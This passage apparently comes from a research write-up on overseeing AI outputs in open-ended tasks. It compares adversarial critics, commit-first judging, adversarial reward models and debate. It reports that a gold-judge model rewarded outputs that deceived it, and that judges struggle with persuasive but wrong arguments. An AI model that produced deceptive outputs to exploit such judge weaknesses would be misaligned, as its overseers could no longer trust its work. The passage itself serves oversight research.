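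Even when a task has no single right answer, a developer can often check parts of the output, such as the facts in a report or the behaviour of a program. An adversarial critic directs these checks to the most likely errors, but it can't help with qualities that no validator measures, such as how well the report is organised. Commit-first judging, by contrast, needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be compared.

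For the remaining qualities, a developer has to rely on another model's judgement, through Adv-RM or debate. Tests of Adv-RM on general assistant prompts provide some direct evidence for these qualities, although the evaluators were mostly AI models. Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics, and warn that judges may find persuasive but wrong arguments much harder to recognise when there is no objective answer.

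Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying open-ended tasks with a more powerful model as the gold check and smaller models as generator and judge. Liu and colleagues used that design for their reasoning judges, and the gold model gave high scores to outputs that deceived it. A test of debate on such tasks would therefore also need people to read a sample of the outputs, with enough time and information to check the generator's claims.
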